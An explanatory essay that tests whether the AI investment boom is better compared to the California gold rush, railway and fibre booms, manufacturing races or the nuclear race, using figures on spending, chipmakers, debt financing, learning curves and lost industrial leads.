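# Is the AI boom like a gold rush, a manufacturing race or the nuclear race, and does it matter who gets there first?

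## What is being compared when AI is called a race?

Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies and governments have put very large sums into artificial intelligence (AI). Some people liken this to a gold rush, in which crowds chase a prize that few of them find. Others compare it to the long contests in which industrial countries tried to out-produce one another in steel, cars or electronics, or to the race for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the arms race that followed. These comparisons imply very different rewards for arriving first, and so different answers to how much anyone should pay or risk to do it.

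### What the competitors are building

Much of the money goes into large language models and the data centres that run them. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Better models appear so often that a model can stop counting as frontier AI within months.

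Building a frontier model takes compute, data, algorithms and researchers. Compute is the computing power used to train and run the model, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods that use compute to train the model on that data. People who can improve these methods are scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. The other constraints on AI that he lists include chip factories, the lithography machines that print the chips, electricity, electricians and the capacity of capital markets to pay for it all.

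People in the industry disagree about what matters most for AI progress. Many leaders of AI companies believe in "scaling laws", which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that most of the gains now come from better algorithms, because a tenfold increase on today's data centres is close to impossible. The disagreement affects how easily a rival could catch up, since it would have to buy chips or build factories to make them, but may only have to read a paper or hire someone away to get an idea.

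As of late 2026, a few American companies lead. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the biggest drivers of AI innovation. The government's part looks small by comparison. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. The best Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are some months behind, though it is harder to say how many. They are known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ferguson reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, the company estimated that open-source models and foreign programs would match it within six to eighteen months.

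Much of the excitement is about what might come next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans across virtually all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest the gap might be as large as the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, and means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could be transformative without matching people at everything, and an AGI would not be transformative if nobody used it.

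People who expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Rendall and colleagues point out that the loop could include chip design and manufacture as well as software, and they think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks. The disagreement matters because a lead of a few months might become permanent if the loop runs fast, whereas a slow loop would make AI more like other industries, though on a larger scale.

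### Two contests under one name

Ferguson describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The companies compete for revenue and for whatever they hope will bring it. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists AGI, self-improving AI, talent, the best models, and the models that merely score best on tests. States compete for power, by which officials mean military strength, economic weight and a say over the technical standards that other countries use. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that when DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that in 1957 convinced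 many Americans that they were falling behind.

The contest between AI companies and the contest between countries can have different outcomes. An AI company that raised money on the promise of huge profits could go bankrupt while its country keeps the data centres, the engineers and the cheap AI. If one American company overtakes another, it matters a great deal to their shareholders but hardly changes the balance between the United States and China. Selling advanced chips to China is good business for a chipmaker even if it reduces the American lead.

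Companies nonetheless cite the contest between states when they argue about policies that affect them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how the same story became an argument against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the race to AGI is, in practice, among companies, most of them American.

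That dismisses the state contest too quickly. A story can serve the interests of the people who tell it and still be true, and the Trump administration has made global AI dominance its stated national strategy, which Ferguson thinks gives Beijing rational grounds for feeling insecure. The better objection is that the two governments may have different goals. A report by the bank JPMorganChase describes the US as betting on frontier capability and China as pursuing deployment at scale through rapid adoption at home, cheap "good enough" open models, and exports of Chinese technology to developing countries. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

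The two contests reinforce each other. Anthropic, a private company, argued in May 2026 that American policymakers should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Ferguson expects that a truce between the superpowers would also make the American companies less ruthless with one another.

### Five questions to put to any comparison

"Race" is already a metaphor, and Arbel and Tokson object to it because a race has a finish line. The space race had one, when an astronaut planted a flag on the Moon. They see nothing equivalent in AI. But plenty of real contests lack a finish line and still have winners and losers, so it helps to ask about more than the ending:

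1. What is the prize?
2. Is the prize finite, so that one party's gain leaves less for the rest?
3. Can latecomers copy the winner?
4. Who gains besides the winner?
5. What ends the contest?

Being first matters most when the prize is finite and nobody can copy the winner, and much less when the prize keeps growing and followers can learn from the leader's mistakes.

| | Gold rush | Manufacturing race | Nuclear race |
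|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize** | Gold in the ground | Sales, and the capacity to produce | A weapon that rivals lack; later, safety from theirs |
| **Finite?** | Yes: each nugget has one finder | No: markets grow | A monopoly is; it lasts until a second state has the bomb |
| **Can latecomers copy?** | The method, yes; the same gold, no | Yes, over years, sometimes more cheaply | Yes, at great expense; the Soviet Union took four years |
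| **Who else gains?** | Merchants, shippers, toolmakers | Buyers everywhere, and suppliers | Allies under the winner's protection; others mostly bear risk |
| **What ends it?** | The easy gold runs out | Nothing fixed; the lead passes on | A working bomb ends the first race; fear and treaties restrain the second |

The nuclear column covers two races that people often confuse. The first was the wartime effort to build a bomb before Germany did, which had a clear end. The second was the American–Soviet arms race, which began in earnest after the American monopoly on the bomb (August 1945 to August 1949) and which neither side could finish first. People who call for a new Manhattan Project, after the American programme that built the bomb, have the wartime race in mind, while those who call for arms control are thinking of the later one. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia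 Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found an even wider range of comparisons, with different works using the secrecy of the 1940s, deterrence, inspections, or the safety rules for power stations.

For AI, every row is in dispute. The prize might be a share of a growing market or a one-time chance at superintelligence. Copying looks easy in some cases. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release helped competitors by showing them that the approach worked. But they concede that leads in chip-printing machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. Frontier AI depends on both factories and ideas that spread easily.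 Those who expect runaway self-improvement think the race has a finish line.

### How an argument from analogy works, and how it fails

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the argument in three steps: the source resembles the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or something like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they might also have inhabitants.

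The similarities Reid listed were all real, but he did not know which of them, if any, make a planet habitable. John Stuart Mill later appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the other planets. Counting similarities does not help, since some are irrelevant. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, therefore proposed stricter conditions. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to how the source works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal condition too restrictive in general, partly because it would rule out good analogies in mathematics, but the condition seems about right for economic and military history.

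In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. So the fact that a data centre looks nothing like a mining camp doesn't count against the gold-rush comparison.

The California gold rush of 1849 is evidence that most AI companies will lose money only if the causes that made prospectors poor are also present in AI. One important cause was that more and more people were digging for a limited amount of easily reached gold. If demand for AI keeps growing, that cause is missing, and the comparison doesn't support the prediction, even though both booms have crowds of newcomers, excited newspapers and a few spectacular fortunes. AI companies might still lose money, for example by undercutting each other's prices, but the evidence for that would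 come from the history of manufacturing.

Unlike a nuclear bomb, which is a specific weapon, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. According to Hatz, that is the main reason scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that one could develop in military uses of AI. She does not dismiss the comparison, however. Nuclear history supplies a precise vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, and its failures are instructive even where the technologies differ. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. An AI treaty designed around one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason.

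Modest conclusions from an analogy are also safer. The gold rush comparison is a fair reason to check whether AI revenue can cover the spending, but predicting a crash requires evidence about AI itself.

### Why the choice matters

Each comparison is relevant to different people and implies different actions. Investors who see a gold rush should prepare for a bust, and perhaps favor AI companies' suppliers over the companies themselves. A government that sees a manufacturing race should build capacity in chips, power generation and skills, and get ordinary businesses to use AI. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, similarly calls a country's capacity for diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide use, "pivotal". Those who see a nuclear race can try to win or negotiate. A congressional commission on relations with China chose the first in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan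 Project-like program" to reach AGI, while Ferguson argues for détente and AI arms control.

In Washington, the nuclear comparison is the most popular. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that it has beaten at least fifty others, and notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison's popularity could help create a race, because governments react to what they believe about each other. If Washington spends as though it were in a race, Beijing may see the spending as a threat and respond, giving both governments better evidence that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

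## Does the AI boom resemble a gold rush?

In January 1848 a carpenter named James Marshall found gold at a mill he was building for the landowner John Sutter, in the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada. They tried to keep the find secret. Sam Brannan, a newspaper publisher who owned a store nearby and stood to gain from a crowd, took the news to San Francisco in May. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) reports that four or five thousand miners were at work by June. President Polk confirmed the rumours in December. *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo, 2000) puts the migration that followed at 80,000 to 90,000 people a year in 1849 and 1850. California had at most about 8,000 inhabitants before the rush, excluding most Native Americans, and about 264,000 by 1852.

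### How the California rush worked

Anyone who could get to California could dig for gold without permission and keep what he found. The journey cost roughly $100 to $300 and took six weeks to eight months. In February 1848 the American military commander, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished Mexican mining law there without replacing it, apparently unaware of the gold. Congress considered licences, leases and auctions, but the federal government had little hope of enforcing rules three thousand miles away, and Congress passed no mining law until 1866.

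The miners in each district made their own rules. Clay and Wright examined 52 of these codes, dating from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, and 42 required the holder to keep working it. If he stopped, someone else could legitimately take it over, which miners called claim jumping. Their earlier paper, *Order Without Law?*, describes the rush as close to an open-access race for a small number of very rich deposits. Most claims were poor, so a miner would dig until he knew what he had and then usually move on.

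Arriving early helped a great deal. In 1848 people could scoop gold out of streams. By late 1849 the easy gold near the first finds was gone, and miners had to wash large amounts of gravel through wooden troughs to get at the rest. The Oakland Museum of California says the average find fell from $20 a day to $8 by 1851. Output and the number of miners both peaked in 1852. But the early miners could not easily turn their head start into a lasting advantage, because mining codes kept them from holding much more ground than they could work.

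Wages followed a similar path. Margo's *Daily and monthly wages in California for common labor, artisans, and clerks* gives a common labourer's daily wage as $1.00 in 1847, $7.17 in 1849, $4.20 in 1850 and $2.62 in 1860. These are wages for hired labour, mostly at army posts, not miners' takings, but an employer in 1849 had to offer enough to keep a man from leaving for the diggings. As the diggings got worse and more migrants arrived, he could offer less.

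Clay and Jones (2008), in *Migrating to Riches?*, used the censuses of 1850 and 1852 to study how the migrants fared. They found that the gains were small or even zero for miners, and large for people who did something else. Tiemann (2021), in *Discounting gold*, describes one unhappy miner, Anthony Tasheira, who after a year had saved 75 ounces of gold dust, worth $1,377.40 at the Mint. A labourer on the average wage of 1850 would have earned as much in about 330 days, though he would have had to buy his food out of it. Tasheira later took a job as a bank clerk.

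### Why more miners meant less for each

In economics, "rent" is what a scarce resource yields beyond the cost of working it. If anyone may enter, people keep arriving until the cost of their combined effort has used up the rent, a process called rent dissipation. As an invented example, suppose a goldfield yields $10 million a year however many people dig, and a miner could earn $1,000 a year elsewhere.

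| Miners (invented figures) | Average takings | Average gain over other work | Gain for all miners together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $8 million |
| 5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 12,500 | $800 | –$200 | –$2.5 million |

When there are 5,000 miners, a newcomer comes because he can make $2,000 instead of $1,000. He has no reason to care that someone else would have found the gold he digs up. People stop arriving only when average earnings fall to the $1,000 they could make elsewhere, which happens at 10,000 miners ($10 million ÷ $1,000). The miners still dig up $10 million of gold in total, but they now use $10 million worth of labour to do it. Two thousand people could have dug the same gold while the other eight thousand did useful work elsewhere.

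The gold was also spread more unevenly than the average suggests. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 miners make $50,000 each. They take half the gold, and the other 9,900 get about $505 each, roughly half of what they would have earned at home. People thinking of going would be more likely to hear about the 100 who got rich. News also travelled slowly, and a man who had already paid for his passage had little reason to turn back, so a rush could easily overshoot into the bottom row of the table.

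The argument holds only if anyone can enter and the yield doesn't grow much when more people dig. If one owner had controlled the whole goldfield, he could have hired 2,000 miners and kept most of the rent.

### Selling picks and shovels

Investors take the advice to sell picks and shovels from the California gold rush. It means supplying the people in a rush instead of joining it. Prices in California make this look attractive. The Oakland Museum lists an onion at one dollar, an egg at fifty cents and a bottle of rum at twenty dollars. According to Margo, washing clothes became so expensive that people reportedly sent their laundry to Hawaii or even China by clipper. Merchants knew that their money came from the miners, and they protested when California imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners in 1850. The legislature repealed the tax the next year.

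Clay and Jones's finding supports the advice, but only loosely. Their "nonminers" were everyone in California who did other work, and many gained from high wages without selling anything to miners. Suppliers also had competitors, and supplying a rush is a good business only while it is hard for others to enter. Gold dust was not money until the Mint turned it into coin, so San Francisco bankers bought dust and shipped it east. In September 1850 one of them, James King of William, valued his dust at $16.25 an ounce, when the Mint typically returned between $17.50 and $17.70. By March 1851 a group of bankers had agreed to pay $17, and before long they were paying $17.40. Their margin before freight and insurance had shrunk from more than a dollar an ounce to thirty cents at most.

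### Who is making money from AI?

Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta comes to more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion. Some of this money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI explains most of the growth.

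A good part of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Its gross margin was about 75 per cent, so its products cost about a quarter of what customers paid for them. San Francisco's bankers could not keep a margin like that because new rivals kept arriving by steamer, whereas a rival to Nvidia has to design a competitive chip and find a factory able to make it.

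The prospectors are harder to identify. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build AI models but also rent computing power to other developers, so they are both prospectors and merchants. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble prospectors more closely. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, describes their revenues as comparatively modest, and they need outside investors to pay for their plans.

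In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that this was the largest flotation on record. At the end of the first day, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. If its shareholders want yearly profits equal to even 4 per cent of that price, Anthropic will have to earn $70 billion a year, a little more than Nvidia now earns in a quarter. The flotation is therefore evidence of what investors expect from AI developers, but not yet of what developers can earn. Miners in the California gold rush could also profit from buyers' expectations, because most of the early mining codes let them sell their claims. A miner could do well out of a promising claim even if the buyer never found gold in it.

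Investors do not seem very sure what to expect. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. The Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, fell by more than 4.5 per cent just after the flotation, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*. Days after Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled, its shares were down 40 per cent in a month. That fall is a poor gauge of the AI boom, because Nvidia had troubles of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, although Nvidia later reinstated him, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. American securities regulators had also opened an inquiry into its accounting, which is at an early stage and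 may not lead to charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

### Borrowing, and lending to the customers

Until recently the large technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the profits of their other businesses. That was reassuring, because a company that wastes borrowed money can ruin its lenders as well as hurt its shareholders. The companies are now less able to fund themselves this way. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026 four of the five biggest spenders, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

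Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners counts $95 billion of new bonds from Meta, Oracle and Amazon over about a year, and notes that newer companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrow against their chips. Some of the borrowing is hard to see. Johnson and Novelli, who teach at MIT's business school, describe how Meta financed its Hyperion data centre in 2025 by putting $27 billion through a separate company set up for the purpose, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

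Suppliers are also lending to or investing in their customers. Alhambra Partners describes a circle in which Nvidia invests in an AI developer, the developer uses the money to rent computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys more chips from Nvidia. This is not fraudulent in itself, and suppliers in many industries give credit. But part of Nvidia's sales then depends on its own money, and if the developer fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a source of orders. A storekeeper who sells shovels on credit, or for a share of the claim, takes on much of the miner's risk, which one who sells for cash mostly avoids. This weakens the picks-and-shovels argument more than anything else in the AI figures.

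### Where the comparison breaks

Companies have to create an AI model's abilities, whereas gold was in the ground before anyone looked for it. One company's success does not use up the opportunity for others, so if Google trains a model that writes good software, OpenAI can still train one too. A newcomer to AI can also add something that nobody had before, while in the invented goldfield above, all the gold a newcomer took would otherwise have gone to other miners.

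AI companies also compete on price, which gold miners did not. The US Mint bought pure gold at about $20.67 an ounce however much the miners dug, so competition ruined miners by leaving them less to find. AI developers can serve as many customers as their computers can handle, but rivals can undercut them. Either kind of competition can leave the average producer with no profit. In California the gains were lost to unnecessary digging, whereas in an AI price war they go to customers, so AI companies could lose money without that money being wasted.

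Entry is also not open in the same way. Anyone with a website can build a product on somebody else's model, and that part of the industry does resemble a gold rush, but very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Even those few can dissipate the rent if they compete by spending. In another invented case, four companies compete for a $100 billion prize that only one can win, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each company spends the amount that suits it best given what the others spend, each will spend $18.75 billion. Together they will spend $75 billion, three-quarters of the prize's value. With only two companies, the total would be half the prize's value.

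Ahamed sees something like this in the AI boom. He argues that companies may know they are collectively investing too much, but each has reason to continue because it believes the winners' rewards will be enormous. This reasoning applies less if there is more than one prize. If four AI companies can all sell their services profitably, much of their spending is ordinary investment.

The California gold rush was partly wasteful, but it also brought lasting gains. Miners went from pans to cradles to sluices in about two years, and each improvement let them work ground that had been too poor to be worth digging. Clay and Wright point out that prospectors looking for gold also stumbled on the silver of the Comstock Lode in Nevada, and that a gold camp at Butte in Montana became one of the world's great copper mines. Counting all three metals, the West's mineral output rose almost continuously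 after the rush. Wages in California stayed well above their old level, which Margo attributes to the farms, factories and trade that people and capital from the rest of the country built up there. He adds that the Yukon gold rush of the 1890s did nothing similar for southern Alaska. Gold rushes left the most behind in places that had something else to build on, as California did with its good farmland and harbour.

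### Railways and fibre

Since AI companies are building things, many investors prefer to compare them with the companies that built railways and telecommunications networks. In those booms, investors also put huge sums into a new technology before they knew what it would earn, and they often lost their money while the country kept the network.

Ahamed's figures allow a rough comparison of size:

| Boom | Investment as a share of US GDP |
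|---|---|
| Railways, 1870s and 1880s | About 2.5% on average, nearly 5% at the peak in the early 1870s |
| Information technology, 1995–2000 | Rising from 3% to nearly 5% |
| AI, as projected in mid-2026 for the next few years | 2–3% |

The middle row covers all investment in information technology, including ordinary office computers, so the speculative part was smaller than it looks. By this measure, the AI boom has roughly reached the railways' average but is still well below their peak.

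The size of an investment boom does not by itself predict a crash. The Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal reports that investment in the American chemical industry rose from 1 per cent of GDP to more than 6 per cent in the early twentieth century. It argues that chemistry is a better comparison for AI than railways because both chemistry and AI changed nearly every other industry. The railway comparison is still useful because it identifies a possible cause of failure. Railways and data centres both require companies to spend heavily, often with borrowed money, years before they know how many customers they will have. City Journal calls the comparison a category error because AI is not a form of transport, but that objection does not address the shared risk.

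In Britain in the 1840s, investors rushed to buy railway shares. Prices collapsed after 1845, and many shareholders lost heavily. Companies never built many of the lines Parliament had approved, but the lines they did build became the core of the national network.

America's crash of 1873 is the most instructive for AI because of how the railways had borrowed. Between 1865 and 1872 the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction. Companies built competing lines along the same routes, and others through country with too few people to fill the trains. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of about 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the best-known banker in the country, had promised to raise $100 million for a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific, but by the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million. Ahamed describes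 how Cooke kept the work going with his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time, although the railway would not pay anything back for years. When the New York banks stopped lending to him in September, his bank closed. The stock exchange shut for ten days, and within two years a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

Construction recovered after about five years, and the railways had further booms and busts. The panic of 1893 began with a shortage of gold and credit, according to Alhambra Partners, and the railways suffered because they were deep in debt. The firm estimates that about a quarter of them went bankrupt in each of the two crashes. The banker J.P. Morgan took over failed lines and made them profitable, and the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller got low freight rates from railways desperate for traffic.

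The dot-com crash followed a similar pattern. Alhambra Partners says that more than 800 internet companies sold shares to the public between 1995 and 2000, and fewer than half survived. Meanwhile, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and two of the largest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Their shareholders lost nearly everything and their lenders lost a great deal. Much of the fibre lay unused at first, but cloud companies and video services later used it.

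In these cases, the first builders often did worse than the people who later bought what they had built. A railway that could not earn enough to repay $100 million of debt could be very profitable for someone who had bought it for $30 million. An AI company that hopes to gain by building early must be able to survive a crash, as Amazon did in 2001, or a competitor may end up with its data centres.

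### What would an AI crash leave behind?

Fibre that lay unused in 2002 was still good years later, but AI chips become outdated even in storage. If a company left the leading chips in a warehouse for five years, newer ones would do far more work for the same electricity. Johnson and Novelli warn that some of the equipment behind today's loans may be obsolete before the borrowers repay them. Ageing chips do keep some value, since a chip too slow to train the best models can still run models that answer people's everyday questions. But where electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up a place where a new one could earn more, so its owner may retire it while it still works.

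The usual reply is that a data centre is more than its chips. The building, the substation and the power lines that supply it can last for decades, and a later owner can put in new chips if the building can power and cool them. Railways and fibre networks also outlasted some of their parts. Railway companies replaced their brittle iron rails with steel ones once steel became cheap, but kept the routes, with their cuttings, bridges and legal rights of way. Telecoms companies sent much more data through old fibre by changing the electronics at each end.

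The strength of this reply depends on how the money is split between chips and longer-lasting assets. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that out of every $100 a company spends $60 on chips that last five years and $40 on buildings and power equipment that last 25. If assets lose value evenly, after ten years the chips are worthless and the rest is worth $24. A railway that cost $100 and lasted 40 years would still be worth $75. Anyone who bought the old data centre would also have to spend another $60 on chips before using it for frontier work.

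The objection seems right about lenders, who will lose money if their loans outlast the chips, and mostly right about everyone else, who would get less lasting benefit per dollar invested than railway passengers did. One advantage of the chips' short lives is that a surplus shrinks quickly once companies stop buying, whereas surplus track or fibre can hold prices down for many years. A bust would also leave assets that outlast the chips, including better algorithms, open-weight models and the skills of thousands of engineers who know how to run large data centres. The collapse of 2001 also left a skilled workforce, which Alhambra Partners counts among the reasons for the internet's later success.

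### Is it a bubble?

People who call AI a bubble may mean that companies are building more than customers will pay for, or that share prices are higher than future profits can justify. Either can be true without the other. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent after the dot-com boom, but the company later needed far more computers than it had at the time.

In late 2026 there is little sign of idle data centres. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies delivered capacity late, which is consistent with a shortage. Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because its customers are buying for the use they expect, sometimes with money from Nvidia. A better test is what ordinary businesses will pay without a subsidy. Senior executives at large companies who spoke to Johnson and Novelli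 in 2025 all expected AI to save money, but almost none could confidently point to a new source of revenue. Savings can justify a lot of spending on AI, but a business will not pay more for it than it saves.

Alhambra Partners guesses that there is a 60 per cent chance of a crash, a 30 per cent chance that today's leading AI companies earn enough to survive, and a 10 per cent chance that the boom continues. Nobody has a good way to check these numbers. The financing deserves more attention than the odds because it determines how far the damage would spread. If Microsoft has built too many data centres with its own cash, its shareholders will have a few bad years. A company that has borrowed against its chips, and will still owe money after they stop earning any, is more like Jay Cooke, who could not wait for his railway to make money because his depositors could withdraw theirs at any time.

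## Does AI resemble a manufacturing race?

A manufacturer can profit from an early start in a way that a gold miner could not, because people who make a product get better at making it. A large factory also spreads the cost of machinery and design over more units. Suppliers set up near their biggest customers, and a firm that can get a new part the next day will improve its product faster than one that waits a month for a ship. Wide use at home brings in money for the next factory. But latecomers can acquire all of these advantages, and in several industries they have overtaken the country that started first.

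### How much is a head start worth?

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour that went into each plane fell by about 20 per cent. Many other products show the same pattern at different rates, and economists call it Wright's law:

cost = C₁·x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative output (everything made so far), and b measures how quickly costs fall with experience. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

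Suppose two firms have the same C₁ and b, and each learns only from what it makes itself. The leader's cost advantage then depends only on how many times more it has made:

| Leader's cumulative output compared with its rival's | How much cheaper the leader is |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% |
| 4 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 52% |
| 100 times | 77% |

So a firm that has made twice as many units as its rival has a unit cost only 20 per cent lower. The rival can cancel that advantage with lower wages, a newer plant or anything else that takes a fifth off C₁. The advantage also shrinks unless the leader keeps outselling the rival. If the leader has made two million units and the follower one million, and each then makes eight million more, the totals are ten million and nine million, and the leader's unit cost is about 3 per cent lower.

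A leader can defend itself by selling below cost, so that the rival gets no orders and no practice. If this works, the leader moves down the table while the rival stays where it was. This is expensive, and it may fail if the rival's government will pay for the practice.

Know-how also leaks to competitors when engineers change jobs and when equipment makers sell newcomers machinery that incorporates much of what earlier customers learned. If all know-how leaked immediately, each firm's costs would depend on the whole industry's output, and the leader would have no cost advantage.

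### Inventors who lost the lead

Experience did not protect the American lead in solar cells. Bell Laboratories in New Jersey demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the price of solar panels has since fallen by roughly 20 per cent for each doubling of output. Yet by 2005 American firms made less than a tenth of the world's cells.

| | Early leader | Later leader |
|---|---|---|
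| **All manufacturing** | Britain, 32% in 1870 | United States, 36% in 1913 |
| **Solar cells** | United States, about 45% in 1995 | Japan, nearly half in 2005; China, about 45% in 2010 and 85% in 2021 |
| **Lithium-ion batteries** | Japan, nearly all in the late 1990s | China, about three-quarters in 2022 |

The manufacturing shares are League of Nations estimates. The solar figures come from the Earth Policy Institute and, for 2021, the International Energy Agency, which also supplied the Chinese battery figure.

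Chinese solar firms did not have to repeat fifty years of American experience. Shi Zhengrong learned the technology at an Australian university before founding Suntech, the first large Chinese producer. Chinese companies bought much of their early machinery from Western suppliers, and German subsidies for rooftop panels gave them customers. Cheap credit and nearby suppliers then helped them build bigger factories than anyone else.

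The solar manufacturers that won their race did not get rich from it. They built more factories than the world needed, prices collapsed, and several of the largest manufacturers lost heavily in 2024, while buyers got cheap panels. For companies that expect market leadership in AI to pay for itself, this is a more worrying precedent than the gold rush.

Batteries followed a similar course. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991, drawing on work by scientists in Britain and America as well as Japan. South Korean producers overtook the Japanese in the early 2010s, and Chinese producers then overtook both.

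A list of lost leads is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out the leads that lasted. American and British companies, for example, have been among the top makers of jet engines since the 1940s. Even the leads in the table lasted for decades, and a country can gain a lot in that time. Britain's factories also produced far more in 1913 than in 1870, even though other countries' output grew faster.

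### Spreading a technology or pioneering it

To explain why the United States overtook Britain, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in a Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), that general-purpose technologies matter more than a few leading industries. He says a country gains from these technologies by getting many industries to use them, which is a slow process. The usual account is that great powers rise by pioneering leading industries, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

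Ding's best example is iron. In the 1780s the English ironmaster Henry Cort developed puddling, a way of making wrought iron by stirring molten pig iron in a furnace. It gave Britain cheap wrought iron before its rivals had it. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports and brought in no great monopoly profit, so Britain did not grow rich by selling iron to the world, as it should have if leading industries were what counted. According to Ding, the main effect on growth came only from about 1815, once puddled iron had encouraged precision machining and other industries had begun to use iron machinery.

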